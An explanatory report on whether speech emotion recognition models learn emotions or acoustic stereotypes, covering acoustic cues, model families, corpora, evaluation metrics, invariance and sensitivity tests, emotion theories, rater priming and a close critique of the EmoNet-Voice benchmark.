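# Shortcut learning in speech emotion recognition: testing whether models learn emotions or acoustic stereotypes

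## How machines recognise emotion in speech, and what a shortcut is

Speech emotion recognition is the task of predicting which emotion listeners hear in a recording of someone talking. The prediction may be a category, such as anger or sadness, or a score on a scale. Researchers have worked on the task for more than two decades, mostly for use in voice assistants, call centres and mental health care, and their systems now do well on clear, energetic expressions. A system may perform well because it has learned what the many expressions of anger have in common, or because it responds to a single property, such as loudness, that happens to go with anger in the recordings used. Machine-learning researchers call a rule based on such a property a shortcut.

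### From a sound wave to acoustic cues

In one recording, a speaker says "It is time to get ready" in an angry voice into a laptop's microphone. For *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?*, Borre, Wold and colleagues (2025) collected 384 recordings of this sentence and its Danish translation from 24 Danish speakers, who tried to sound happy, sad, angry or calm. The words are the same in every recording within each language, so the difference between the angry and calm versions is in the voice.

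A microphone turns speech into a waveform, a list of numbers that traces air pressure, typically with 16,000 numbers per second. A single number can't show pitch or loudness, so software computes acoustic cues, the measurable properties of the voice, from short overlapping slices of the wave. Pitch corresponds roughly to how fast the vocal folds open and close. Loudness follows the energy of the wave, and speaking rate is the number of syllables or words per second. Voice quality depends on how the vocal folds vibrate. Its measures include jitter, the irregularity in timing from one cycle to the next; shimmer, the irregularity in strength; and the ratio of harmonics to noise, which drops when a voice turns hoarse. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2025) adds the spectral slope, which is how quickly energy falls off towards higher frequencies. The slope is steep in a breathy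 voice and flatter in a tense one.

Angry speech is typically faster and louder than neutral speech, with a higher and more variable pitch, according to *The Contribution of Sound Intensity in Vocal Emotion Perception*. Emotions share these tendencies. Panic is also loud, for example, so it cannot be distinguished from rage by loudness alone.

### Three families of system

In the oldest design, engineers decide which cues to measure and a classifier learns how to combine them. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026) describes one standard set, eGeMAPS, which has 88 parameters. It reduces a two-second recording from about 32,000 numbers to 88, among them summaries of pitch and loudness. A support vector machine then fits a boundary between the angry clips and the rest in that 88-dimensional space. A Gaussian mixture model instead estimates how the measurements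 are distributed for each emotion, and the system picks the emotion under which the new clip is most probable. Shortcuts are easier to look for in this design because the list of inputs is short and readable. However, the classifier can't use anything outside the list, and *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) notes that nobody has found one set of features that works best across speakers, texts and speaking rates.

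Most researchers have since moved to speech encoders, which are networks trained on large amounts of speech without emotion labels to turn audio into vectors. wav2vec 2.0 learns by picking the right content for hidden stretches of audio from among decoys. HuBERT instead predicts which cluster of sounds belongs in each gap, and WavLM does the same with noise and other voices mixed in. OpenAI's Whisper was trained mainly to transcribe speech, using about 680,000 hours of audio paired with text.

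To get an emotion out of such an encoder, a researcher adds a small network and trains it on labelled clips. For each of K emotions it produces a number z, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to lower −log p for the correct label, averaged over the training clips. If the small network gives our recording a probability of 0.9 for anger, the penalty is small, whether the 0.9 came from vocal tension, loudness or the words spoken.

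A system that takes only audio may still rely on the words rather than the tone of voice. Li points out that the usual training targets favour reconstructing what someone said, which may lead an encoder to discard fine detail about how they said it. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* describes Whisper as strongly biased towards literal meaning, and the self-supervised encoders as mixing prosody (the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timing of speech) inseparably with the sounds that make up the words.

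Audio language models are the newest family. An encoder turns the recording into vectors, which a large language model processes along with a written instruction to produce a text answer. *HyPASE* (2026) describes several ways researchers now adapt these models to emotion, including instruction tuning with step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning. The models can also work without adaptation. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) gave two open models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, a list of permitted emotions and an instruction to choose exactly one. They counted a reply that matched no permitted label as wrong.

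The wording of the instruction, or prompt, strongly affected the results. Zhang and colleagues tested five prompts on 35 corpora. Some prompts asked the model to transcribe the speech first or to describe the voice. Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1 scores with the best and worst prompts differed by more than 20 points on 11 corpora, and by 49 points on one of those. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100. For each emotion, it combines how many of that emotion's clips the model finds with how often the model is right when it names that emotion, then averages the results across emotions. A score for an audio language model therefore reflects both the model and its prompt. Even with the best prompt, both models scored below conventionally trained systems on all 30 corpora where a comparison was possible.

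Audio language models can also explain their answers, but these explanations are uncertain evidence of which cues the models use. A model can describe acoustic cues fluently and still give the wrong answer. In one example from Dutta, six human annotators all heard a clip as fearful, but Gemini 3 labelled it happy and cited a bright, "smiling" quality in the voice. Dutta chose this clip to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how often this happens.

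### What the label records

The speaker of our recording meant to sound angry, but listeners might not hear anger. According to the overview by Zhang and colleagues, acted corpora are mostly labelled with the emotion the actor intended, while corpora of natural speech are labelled with the emotion listeners perceived. Neither label is the emotion the speaker felt. In *Unrequited Emotions*, Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026) argue that when other people supply the labels, the task is more accurately described as finding how third parties perceive the speaker, although researchers often present it as finding speakers' true emotions.

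Listeners can disagree about the emotion in a clip. If one of five listeners hears neutral speech, two hear anger and two hear sadness, a majority vote has no winner. For five corpora, Zhang and colleagues also score models against the full distribution of votes, which for this clip would be 0.2 neutral, 0.4 anger and 0.4 sadness. But in one of those corpora, MSP-Podcast, they leave out the clips on which listeners reached no agreement.

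Instead of choosing a category, listeners can score a recording on scales. The two most common are valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the state is) and arousal (how energetic it is). Borre and colleagues used a system built on wav2vec 2.0 that predicts these scores. In their pilot study, the target for anger was valence −0.3 and arousal +0.4, and the target for calm was valence +0.2 and arousal −0.6. They measured error as the straight-line distance between target and prediction, so a prediction of zero on both scales for an angry recording would have an error of 0.5. Scales can also distinguish states that a single category would combine. Li's example is "hot" and "cold" anger, which are both unpleasant and dominant, but hot anger is high in arousal and cold anger is low.

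### Arousal, intensity and prototypicality

The word "intensity" is ambiguous in this literature. Borre and colleagues define arousal as the intensity of an emotion, Li glosses it as "intensity or activation", and in acoustics sound intensity means something close to loudness. To find shortcuts, we need separate names for three properties.

The arousal of an emotion category is how activated people usually are in that state: high for anger, low for contentment. Intensity belongs to a single recording and is the strength with which the speaker expresses the emotion in it. A deeply contented voice expresses contentment intensely and is still calm. Prototypicality also belongs to the single recording. An expression is prototypical if most listeners would call it a clear, typical example of its emotion. Some invented cases show how the three come apart:

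| Recording | Arousal of the category | Intensity | Prototypicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shouted fury | high | high | high |
| Fury in a low, level voice | high | high | low |
| Mild irritation, a slight edge in the voice | high | low | low |
| Deep contentment, slow and soft | low | high | high |

Listeners would probably rate a furious speaker's level voice as low in arousal, although anger as a category is high in arousal.

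Experimental evidence suggests that these properties do not always rise and fall together, and that the most intense expression of an emotion need not be its clearest. *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect* (Holz, Larrouy-Maestri and Poeppel, 2021) used 480 wordless vocalisations that expressed six emotions at four levels of intensity. Listeners' arousal ratings rose steadily with intensity, from 3.6 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, but their accuracy in naming the emotion rose from 49% at low intensity to 58% at strong intensity, then fell to 43% at peak intensity (chance was 17%). Anger, pain, pleasure and surprise were all hardest to name at the peak, while achievement became easier and fear hardly changed. Naming accuracy is only a rough measure of prototypicality, and results for wordless sounds may not apply to speech.

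In speech, the relation between intensity and recognition also depends on the emotion. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* reports an earlier experiment that raised the intensity of vocal expressions in steps of 10%. Recognition of anger improved in proportion to intensity, whereas recognition of happiness improved only at high intensities.

A system can recognise anger well but contentment badly, and arousal may explain this difference between categories. Performance can also vary within one category, as when a system recognises shouted anger but misses anger spoken in a level voice. The average score for anger can look good in both cases.

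### The recordings

Seven corpora, six acted and one natural, appear often in this field. Most of the figures below come from Zhang and colleagues.

- RAVDESS has 24 professional actors speaking 1,440 clips in eight emotions, including calm, at normal and strong intensity.
- EMO-DB has ten German speakers acting seven emotions, in 535 clips originally and 816 in the 2025 release.
- SAVEE has four men acting seven emotions in English, in 480 clips.
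- CREMA-D has 91 actors and 7,442 clips in six emotions, with both the intended emotion and the one listeners perceived.
- TESS has 2,800 clips in seven emotions from only two speakers.
- IEMOCAP has about 12 hours of scripted and improvised dialogue between ten actors in pairs, and many researchers use a subset of 5,531 clips in four categories.
- MSP-Podcast takes its speech from podcasts, and the version in *VoxEmo* has 212,801 clips from 3,711 speakers, with labels from listeners.

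The small acted corpora have shaped the field far more than their size would suggest. In a survey of 88 papers, Wong and colleagues found that 41% used IEMOCAP, 17% EMO-DB and 9% RAVDESS. Anger was covered in 76% of the papers, boredom in 15% and calm in 7%. *The Mirror to Our Soul?* points out that studies of acted speech have typically dealt with high-intensity emotion and studies of natural speech with low-intensity emotion. If a model performs worse on podcasts than on actors, the cause could therefore be the acting, the intensity, or both.

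### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of clips that the system labels correctly. It is misleading when one category dominates. If a test set has 700 neutral clips and 100 each of angry, happy and sad ones, a system that always answers "neutral" has an accuracy of 70%.

Average recall per class corrects for this. The recall of a class is the share of its clips that the system finds, and the average gives every class the same weight however many clips it has:

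$$\text{average recall} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{correct clips in class } c}{\text{all clips in class } c}$$

The always-neutral system finds all of the neutral clips and none of the others, so its average recall is 25%, the same as guessing among four classes. Papers name these measures inconsistently, so checking the formula is safer than relying on the name. Dutta reports "unweighted average recall", meaning the average just defined, but Li uses "unweighted accuracy" for plain accuracy, and his formula for "weighted accuracy" gives the same number.

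For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and listeners' ratings follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same for rank order. Neither registers a constant error. If listeners rate five clips 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for arousal and a system predicts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, both coefficients are a perfect 1. The concordance correlation coefficient penalises the offset as well as the scatter. It sets D, the mean squared difference between ratings and predictions, against the value D would take if the two were unrelated. With m and s for the means and standard deviations of the listeners' ratings (L) and the system's predictions (P), it is

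$$\text{CCC} = 1-\frac{D}{s_L^2+s_P^2+(m_L-m_P)^2}$$

and for the five clips, where D is 4 and the denominator 8, it comes to 0.5.

### Loud means angry

Now suppose a corpus has 1,000 angry clips, of which 900 are loud, and 1,000 clips of other emotions, of which 100 are loud. A system trained on it ends up with the rule "loud means angry". On new recordings with the same make-up, the rule does this:

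| | Loud | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 900 correct | 100 missed |
| Other | 100 wrongly called angry | 900 correct |

The rule labels 1,800 of 2,000 clips correctly, an accuracy of 90%. Its average recall is also 90%, because it finds nine tenths of each class. Average recall can reveal problems caused by an imbalance between classes, as it did for the always-neutral system, but here the imbalance is within each class.

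The rule's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level, on recordings in which loudness is independent of anger. For example, if half the speakers in each group sit close to the microphone and their clips are loud, the rule correctly labels the 500 angry clips that are loud and the 500 other clips that are quiet. The share of loud clips makes no difference. If a fraction p of each group is loud, the rule is right on 1,000p angry clips and 1,000(1 − p) others, which adds up to 1,000 out of 2,000.

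The rule misses every case of quiet anger in both sets of recordings. It uses only loudness, so it labels a quiet clip "not angry" whatever its pitch, rhythm, voice quality or words. These misses made up only 5% of the clips in the original corpus, and the overall score of 90% hid them. Scoring the quiet angry clips separately would have revealed a recall of zero without any new recordings. A real system combines many cues, so it would probably miss quiet anger often but not always.

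A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when an incidental correlation changes. Such a rule can be reasonable, since loudness, for example, is real evidence of anger, and in most recordings a listener would use it too. It becomes a problem when a system uses nothing else.

A model could use the whole profile of typical anger (fast, loud, high and variable in pitch) as a shortcut, rather than loudness alone, and a similar profile for every other emotion. These profiles are acoustic stereotypes. Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) suggested in *EmoNet-Voice* that current systems may work this way, identifying an emotion by how it typically sounds and missing it when it is expressed differently.

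## Deciding what would count as having learned an emotion

Overall accuracy cannot show whether a model has learned anger or only its typical sound, since the rule "loud means angry" reached 90%. A better test is whether the prediction changes when only the emotion changes, and stays the same when the speaker, sentence, room or loudness changes but the emotion does not.

### Sensitivity and invariance

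Suppose a model gives each recording a score for anger between 0 and 1. Let s(e, c) be the score of a recording that expresses emotion e in circumstances c, which include the speaker, the sentence, the room and the loudness. The first requirement is sensitivity. In any given circumstances, anger must score higher than calm by at least a margin δ:

$$s(\text{anger}, c) - s(\text{calm}, c) \ge \delta$$

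The second requirement is invariance. For any one emotion, a change of circumstances from c to c′ may move the score by no more than a tolerance ε:

$$|s(e, c) - s(e, c')| \le \varepsilon$$

If ε is smaller than δ, every angry recording scores higher than every calm one, even across different speakers and rooms. A change of circumstances can raise a calm recording's score by at most ε, which is less than the margin δ.

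Three invented models show why a test needs both requirements:

| Recording | "Loud means angry" | Same score for everything | Loudness plus other cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud anger | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Quiet anger | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Loud calm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Quiet calm | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The loudness rule fails on both counts. Its score is the same for anger and calm at equal loudness, and it jumps from 0 to 1 when only the loudness changes. The model that gives everything 0.5 is perfectly invariant to loudness but can't distinguish anger from calm. The model in the last column is probably closest to a real system. It separates anger from calm by 0.3 at either loudness, but loudness alone moves its scores by 0.5, so it scores quiet anger below loud calm.

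"Quiet anger" can be a recording of someone shouting, played at a lower volume. The speaker's expression hasn't changed, so the invariance requirement applies directly, provided that listeners still hear the same emotion. It can also be a furious speaker talking quietly, which is a different expression and perhaps a less intense one. The intensity score may then reasonably fall, but the anger score should still be higher than for a calm voice at the same volume.

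Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced both kinds of test for software that analyses text. To test invariance, they swapped place names in tweets to airlines and counted how often the predicted sentiment changed. Google's commercial system failed 20.8% of these tests. To test sensitivity, they added insults such as "You are lame" and checked that the predicted sentiment did not become more positive. The same system failed 34.6% of these tests. Even a version of the language model BERT with 92.7% accuracy on a standard sentiment benchmark got 74% of the answers wrong on one set of sentences, in which a negation came well before the praise it cancelled.

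Tests like the first two need no emotion label for the original example, which is useful where people dispute the labels. However, the tester must know exactly what the change did. A tester can easily swap a place name in a tweet and leave everything else alone. Speech has no equivalent operation because the signal carries words, identity, accent and emotion jointly across time and frequency, as Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*.

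Borre and colleagues asked each speaker to repeat a sentence in different emotions, which comes close to a sensitivity test. But speakers usually get louder when they act angry, so a model that had only learned "loud means angry" could pass. The angry and calm versions would have to be equally loud to rule out this shortcut, and matched in speaking rate, pitch and other features to rule out others. Failing such a test is evidence against the model, but passing it rules out only the shortcuts that the test's designers anticipated.

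### Four explanations of a poor score

A model that does badly on concentration or contentment may have learned a stereotype, but there are three other explanations. The voice may carry too little evidence of these states for anyone to recognise them. The labels may be unreliable. If 20% of the clips labelled "contentment" express something else, even a perfect model will agree with the label on only 80% of them. Or the model may have had too few examples to learn from.

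These explanations make different predictions for the tests in the rest of the report:

| Test | Stereotype | Too little evidence in the voice | Unreliable labels | Too few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play the missed clips to new listeners | They agree on the emotion | They cannot tell from the voice | They often reject the original label | They agree on the emotion |
| Compare typical with atypical expressions | Atypical ones fail, even in common emotions | Model and listeners fail on the same clips | Errors gather on disputed clips | Errors follow the number of training clips |
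| Train a new classifier on the encoder's vectors | It finds the emotion | It stays near chance | It improves with cleaner labels | It improves with more clips |
| Change one acoustic cue | The prediction changes and listeners' judgement does not | No cue has a steady effect on either | Listeners' ratings scatter | The prediction changes erratically |
| Test on another corpus | Fails where the emotion sounds different | Fails on every corpus | Score depends on who did the rating | Rare emotions fail again |
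| Add training clips | Helps if they are atypical | Does not help | Helps little without better labels | Helps |

The table leaves out two of the later tests, splitting the data by speaker and pairing words with a conflicting tone of voice, because they mainly detect other shortcuts, such as recognising the speaker or relying on the words. Those shortcuts can raise a model's score on subtle emotions as easily as lower it.

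More than one explanation can be true at once, and some are hard to separate. The invented corpus had 900 loud angry clips and 100 quiet ones, so a model trained on it would have too few examples of quiet anger and would therefore learn a stereotype. The stereotype explanation is still distinct, because a model can have plenty of examples of an emotion and still miss its unusual forms.

Listeners may disagree about an emotion because the voice is ambiguous or because some raters were careless. Extra ratings can help to tell these causes apart, since careless errors will average out to leave a clear majority, while votes on an ambiguous voice will stay split however many people listen.

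### What emotion labels measure

Both requirements refer to the emotion in a recording, and in most natural corpora listeners decide what that emotion is. This raises an objection to the idea of an acoustic stereotype. If listeners call a clip angry because it is loud, then "angry" is the correct label for that clip, and a model that copies their stereotype has learned what it was trained to learn. A model that detected quiet anger where no listener heard any would be marked wrong.

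I think the objection is right about one version of the claim.

 

Listeners' labels can show that a model misses anger that listeners hear, but not that it misses what speakers really feel. The model should therefore be compared with listeners on the same atypical clips. If listeners recognise anger in a level voice and the model does not, the model has learned something cruder than what its labels contained.

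The emotion listeners hear also depends on how researchers present the clips. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which people rated some sentences as angry in isolation but not within the full conversation. It also describes *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), which compared ratings of sentences in random order with ratings in conversational order. The ratings in conversational order were closer to the speakers' own reports of their emotions, but a model predicted the ratings in random order more easily. A plausible reason is that raters without context have little to judge by except the sound, which is also all the model has. If so, the labels on which models score best may also be the most stereotyped.

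Some recent corpora have labels that do not come from listeners. *VoiceNet* (2026) used an audio model to annotate 8.64 million clips, with 18 groups of prompts for each. Any stereotypes in that model can pass into the labels. *AffectSpeech* (2026) used software to measure each clip's prosody before the written descriptions were produced, and one description gives high pitch and loudness as the evidence for high emotional intensity. A model trained on such descriptions learns the link between loudness and intensity as part of the task, and using that link would raise its score on a test set with the same kind of description.

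### What an "underlying concept" could be

If a model has learned a stereotype instead of the emotion itself, there must be something more to learn, and psychologists disagree about what that is.

Paul Ekman's basic-emotion theory gives the most direct answer. *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) describes each basic emotion as a family of related states with a theme and variations. Ekman and a colleague had identified more than 60 facial expressions of anger, all with the brows lowered and drawn together, the upper eyelid raised and the lips tight. Other movements vary with the occasion and with whether the person is controlling their anger. Ekman distinguishes the theme from a prototype made up of the most common features. He proposes that the theme's core elements evolved and occur "in all instances of an emotion".

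On this theory, a model has learned anger if it detects the core and ignores the variations. Controlled anger must also contain the core, so a model that misses controlled anger has learned the wrong thing. But Ekman's evidence came from faces. He expected each of these emotions to have a distinct vocal expression too, but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown this across Western and non-Western cultures. No speech model could find the core of controlled anger if it appears in the face but not in the voice.

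People sometimes group Klaus Scherer with Ekman, but his view is different. In appraisal theory, a person evaluates an event, for example as a threat or an obstacle, and each evaluation directly produces elements of the expression. In *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) propose that observers infer the individual appraisals and then use rules to get from their pattern to an emotion, rather than matching the face to a template. A model with the concept of anger would do something similar, so it could use the parts to recognise an unfamiliar expression of anger that a model matching whole templates would miss.

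According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the instances of an emotion have no common core. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) treat an emotion word as the name of a category whose instances vary in both physical and mental features. An angry person trying to overcome an obstacle might scowl, smile or laugh, depending on the situation. A shared function may unite the instances. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* gives the example of anger, where the shared goal may be to win in a negotiation or to appear powerful under threat. In *More evidence against the classical view of emotion*, Barrett extends the argument to acoustics and denies that emotions have vocal signatures.

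If Barrett is right, quiet and loud anger may have no sound in common, and a model trained only on voices cannot find a common core of anger because none exists. At best, it can learn the many ways people in a given culture sound angry to one another. An accurate classifier does not refute this theory. Barrett (2017) argues that a classifier finds a statistical summary, which may not match any real instance, just as no family has the average size of 3.14 people. Different studies can also produce different summaries of the same emotion, each accurate on its own data.

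Cross-cultural evidence on voices does not fit the simplest version of either theory. Gendron (2014) found that voices reliably convey affect across cultures, but that the emotions people perceive in them vary. The variation counts against Ekman's expectation of universal vocal signals, although people do understand some of a voice's meaning across cultures. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) reject attempts to reconcile the two theories and argue that the theories require different methods of evaluation.

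A tester can use the two requirements without settling the dispute. Under Ekman's theory, invariance should hold across all speakers and situations, as long as the core is audible. Under Barrett's theory, invariance can hold only for listeners who share a culture and know the situation, so the tester must specify both the listeners and the situation. Under either theory, the model should recognise the atypical expressions that the relevant listeners recognise.

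Barrett and colleagues' criteria for facial expressions also help show what is wrong with a shortcut. Two of them are reliability, meaning that the expression occurs often when the emotion is present, and specificity, meaning that it rarely occurs otherwise. Barrett and colleagues count rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence. In the invented corpus, loudness reaches 90% on both criteria but fails a third, generalisability, because its link to the emotion disappears when speakers sit at different distances from the microphone.

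Even a reliable and specific cue can be a poor guide when the emotion is rare. Suppose 100 of 2,000 calls to a call centre are angry, and 90 of the angry calls and 190 of the other 1,900 are loud. Only 90 of the 280 loud calls, or 32%, are then angry.

### Affective priming

Listeners' ratings also depend on what they heard just before, because the emotion in one stimulus shifts how people perceive the next. Psychologists call this affective priming. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues looked for it in the English MSP-Podcast corpus (about 890,000 annotations) and the Taiwanese Mandarin BIIC-Podcast corpus (about 148,000). Raters in both scored unrelated clips one after another on seven-point scales.

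For each rating, the researchers took the scores that the same person had given in the previous two minutes and compared the new rating with the average from everyone else who rated that clip. If one rater gives a clip 2 for valence and the others average 5, the difference is −3. People rated a clip lower than others did after a run of low scores and higher after a run of high scores, with little difference after neutral scores. For the sequence 1, 1, 2 on valence, the average shift was about −0.7 points. The shifts were generally larger when the clip was unlike the ones before it, such as a calm clip after several excited ones. Categories showed the same pattern, with raters more likely to choose "happy" after a run of happy clips.

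Some of this may reflect raters' habits rather than priming. A person who scores everything high will probably follow a run of high scores with another, even if no clip affects the next. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues compared raters with each other rather than with their own averages, so their analysis does not rule this out. *Affective Priming Score* (2025) describes an experiment with faces that is less open to this objection because it defined the primes by the images shown. Participants tended to label a neutral face with the emotion of the faces before it.

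Martinez-Lucas and colleagues trained a wav2vec 2.0 model on the full English corpus and tested it on sets of clips that differed in expected priming bias but had similar label distributions. For arousal, the concordance correlation was 0.78 on the clips with the strongest downward bias and 0.75 on those with the strongest upward bias. It was only 0.55 on clips with little bias, even though raters agreed far more about those clips. Models trained on the biased clips also did slightly better on the full test set.

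The researchers first suspected that priming helps by making labels more extreme and therefore easier to predict. Their analysis contradicted part of this, since the models were generally more accurate and more certain in the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that raters without a strong prime may anchor on something else, such as volume, accent, gender or audio quality. If this guess is correct, some labels contain a shortcut before training begins.

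Strong priming is rare in this corpus. Only about 6,600 arousal ratings, less than 1% of the total, followed a run of at least three uniformly extreme scores. Each clip also has at least five raters, who heard the clips in different random orders, so many of the shifts cancel out. A shift of 0.7 in one rating moves an average of five ratings by 0.14, but an average of two by 0.35. In the benchmark behind the stereotype claim, Schuhmann and colleagues had two annotators for 4,538 clips, three for 7,719 and four for 343. They mainly assigned extra annotators to clips in which the first two had both heard the emotion, so the clips in which the emotion was hardest to hear tended to have the fewest ratings.

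## Scoring each emotion separately against human agreement

The claim about acoustic stereotypes comes from the EmoNet-Voice benchmark, on which Schuhmann and colleagues scored seven models separately on each of 40 emotions. The models did fairly well on some emotions and barely better than chance on others. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Schuhmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the models learned stereotypes, or because people disagree so much about some emotions that no model could match their ratings. Both explanations can be partly tested with the data in the paper's tables.

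### The clips and the ratings

Every clip is synthetic. A speech-producing version of OpenAI's GPT-4o performed texts designed to evoke one of the 40 emotions, in English, German, Spanish or French and in one of 11 voices. The researchers prompted it to act as an actor auditioning for a film, with strong emotion from the start, natural changes of rhythm and volume, and suitable non-verbal sounds. This produced more than 4,500 hours of speech, from which they took 12,600 clips of about ten seconds each for the benchmark.

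Six people with at least a bachelor's degree in psychology rated the clips. A rater heard a clip, saw the name of one emotion, and chose 0 (not present), 1 (weakly present) or 2 (strongly present). Each of the 40 emotions had 300 clips, and the other 600 clips covered two additional labels, arousal and authenticity. The raters divided the work very unevenly, and one rated 11,605 of the 12,600 clips, so the labels depend heavily on that person.

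The seven models were two versions of Google's Gemini, two versions of GPT-4o, a commercial voice-analysis model from Hume, and the researchers' own EmpathicInsight-Voice Small and Large. Each model scored how strongly a clip expressed an emotion. For each emotion, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each model's scores and the human ratings. A model with a high correlation for teasing might still confuse teasing with amusement, because each correlation uses the scores for only one emotion.

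### The scores by emotion

The results for 12 of the 40 emotions cover the whole range:

| Emotion | Average of the models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teasing | 0.617 | 0.556 | 0.662 |
| Embarrassment | 0.585 | 0.416 | 0.678 |
| Anger | 0.536 | 0.418 | 0.602 |
| Shame | 0.474 | 0.393 | 0.558 |
| Sadness | 0.461 | 0.357 | 0.529 |
| Helplessness | 0.457 | 0.347 | 0.536 |
| Elation | 0.401 | 0.313 | 0.487 |
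| Triumph | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.482 |
| Hope, enthusiasm, optimism | 0.263 | 0.175 | 0.345 |
| Contentment | 0.151 | −0.044 | 0.330 |
| Emotional numbness | 0.123 | 0.092 | 0.145 |
| Concentration | 0.118 | 0.019 | 0.262 |

The discussion section of the June 2025 version assigns some of these numbers to the wrong emotions. For example, it gives 0.123 for contentment, but the results table lists that value for emotional numbness.

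The averages are not all comparable, because some models have no score for some emotions. GPT-4o Audio, the larger of the two GPT-4o models, lacks scores for seven. The researchers attribute such gaps to safety restrictions on sensitive content, such as sexual lust and intoxication. This explanation is doubtful for GPT-4o Audio, which has a score for sexual lust but none for gratitude or hope. The seven emotions it lacks are exactly those with a slash in their names in the paper's list of categories, such as "Hope/Enthusiasm/Optimism", so a fault in handling the names seems more likely than a refusal.

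Hume's model has its own set of emotions, which the researchers matched to theirs by hand. They matched its "empathic pain" to distress, and the correlation was −0.138. Without that figure, the average for distress rises from 0.33 to about 0.41. Hume's model also has the highest score for concentration, 0.262, from its label "entrancement".

### From low scores to stereotypes

Schuhmann and colleagues argue that high-arousal emotions such as anger change the voice in distinctive ways, making pitch and loudness vary more. Calm states such as contemplation may change it too little for current models to detect. All seven models did worse on calm states, so the researchers suspect a general weakness. They suggest that models may be learning acoustic stereotypes, and write that they "excel at detecting prototypical emotional expressions while failing on subtle variations".

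The benchmark did not measure that last difference, which would require comparing typical anger with unusual anger. The published scores compare anger with contentment. The clips are also poorly suited to testing for the difference, because the prompt always specified strong expression. They vary far more in emotion than in how subtly the speaker expresses it.

Arousal does not explain the order of the scores well either. Sadness, shame and helplessness all score about 0.46, higher than elation and triumph and much higher than hope and enthusiasm. Teasing and embarrassment score highest, and the researchers describe both as high in arousal. But their list defines embarrassment with terms that include shyness and awkwardness, which most people would not call energetic.

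Nobody measured the arousal of the 40 categories. Raters judged arousal on 300 clips, but their ratings had a reliability of −0.066, meaning they agreed no better than chance. This also makes the counterexamples less certain. The prompt asked for non-verbal sounds, and the sadness category includes grief and despair, so some sad clips may contain sobbing, which is far from calm.

The order of the emotions changes again with human speech. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six audio models on 280 clips of people acting one of seven emotions. The speakers recorded each script in three emotions, with wording neutral enough to suit all three. On average, the models correctly identified 38.3% of the angry clips and 38.3% of the sad ones, but only 15.0% of the fearful clips and 15.0% of the surprised ones, which is about what guessing would give. In EmoNet-Voice,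 surprise ranked ninth-best of 40 emotions.

The models labeled nearly half of the fearful clips neutral, but when they answered "fearful" they were right 78% of the time. They may have a narrow template of fear that matches only the clearest cases, or they may be biased against the label. A narrow template fits the results for surprise less well, because the models were right only 36% of the time when they used that label. Only one reviewer checked whether each clip expressed its intended emotion, so other listeners may not have called some of the missed clips fearful.

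A model could also have responded to the words rather than the acoustics, because the scripts in EmoNet-Voice were emotional too. LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the benchmark, later tested how much the words matter, using a different speech generator and models from the EmpathicInsight family as judges. In LAION's *MOSS-8B voice-acting · prompting ablation*, clips scored high on every emotion even when the instructions asked for neutral delivery, because the scripts themselves expressed emotions such as fury or terror. Acting instructions raised the score by 0.89 for fear and 0.29 for anger, but hardly at all for disgust or surprise. If the same is true of the EmoNet-Voice clips, the order of the emotions may partly reflect how openly each script states its emotion. Teasing, for example, is easier to recognise from a script than concentration, because someone who is concentrating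 could be talking about anything.

The agreement between the seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two are versions of Gemini, and two are versions of GPT-4o, the model family that produced the clips. The researchers' own two models learned from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored every training clip from 0 to 4 on all 40 emotions. The researchers turned those scores into written descriptions and trained a Whisper encoder to produce the descriptions from the audio. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate small network for each emotion to reproduce Gemini's score. LAION's page for the smaller model, *Empathic-Insight-Voice-Small*, lists the training data as about 5,000 hours of synthetic acting and about 5,000 hours of real-world recordings.

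Any stereotype in Gemini's scores could therefore pass into the researchers' models. Both models scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on most emotions, including embarrassment, where they reached 0.669 and 0.678 against Gemini's 0.529. A model can outperform its teacher without learning more about the emotion, because training averages out the teacher's random errors but keeps the systematic ones. The new models may also have had an advantage because the benchmark's clips came from the same synthetic corpus as much of the training data, and the paper does not say whether the researchers kept those clips out of training.

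### Human disagreement as a limit

The other explanation is that models fail where people disagree. Schuhmann and colleagues report a systematic relation between the two, and propose that agreement between raters may set a practical upper limit on a model's score. They measure agreement with Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of inter-rater reliability, meaning how far the ratings agree beyond what chance would give. For k raters, it compares the variance of each rater's scores, $s_i^2$, with the variance of the raters' summed scores, $s_{\text{sum}}^2$:

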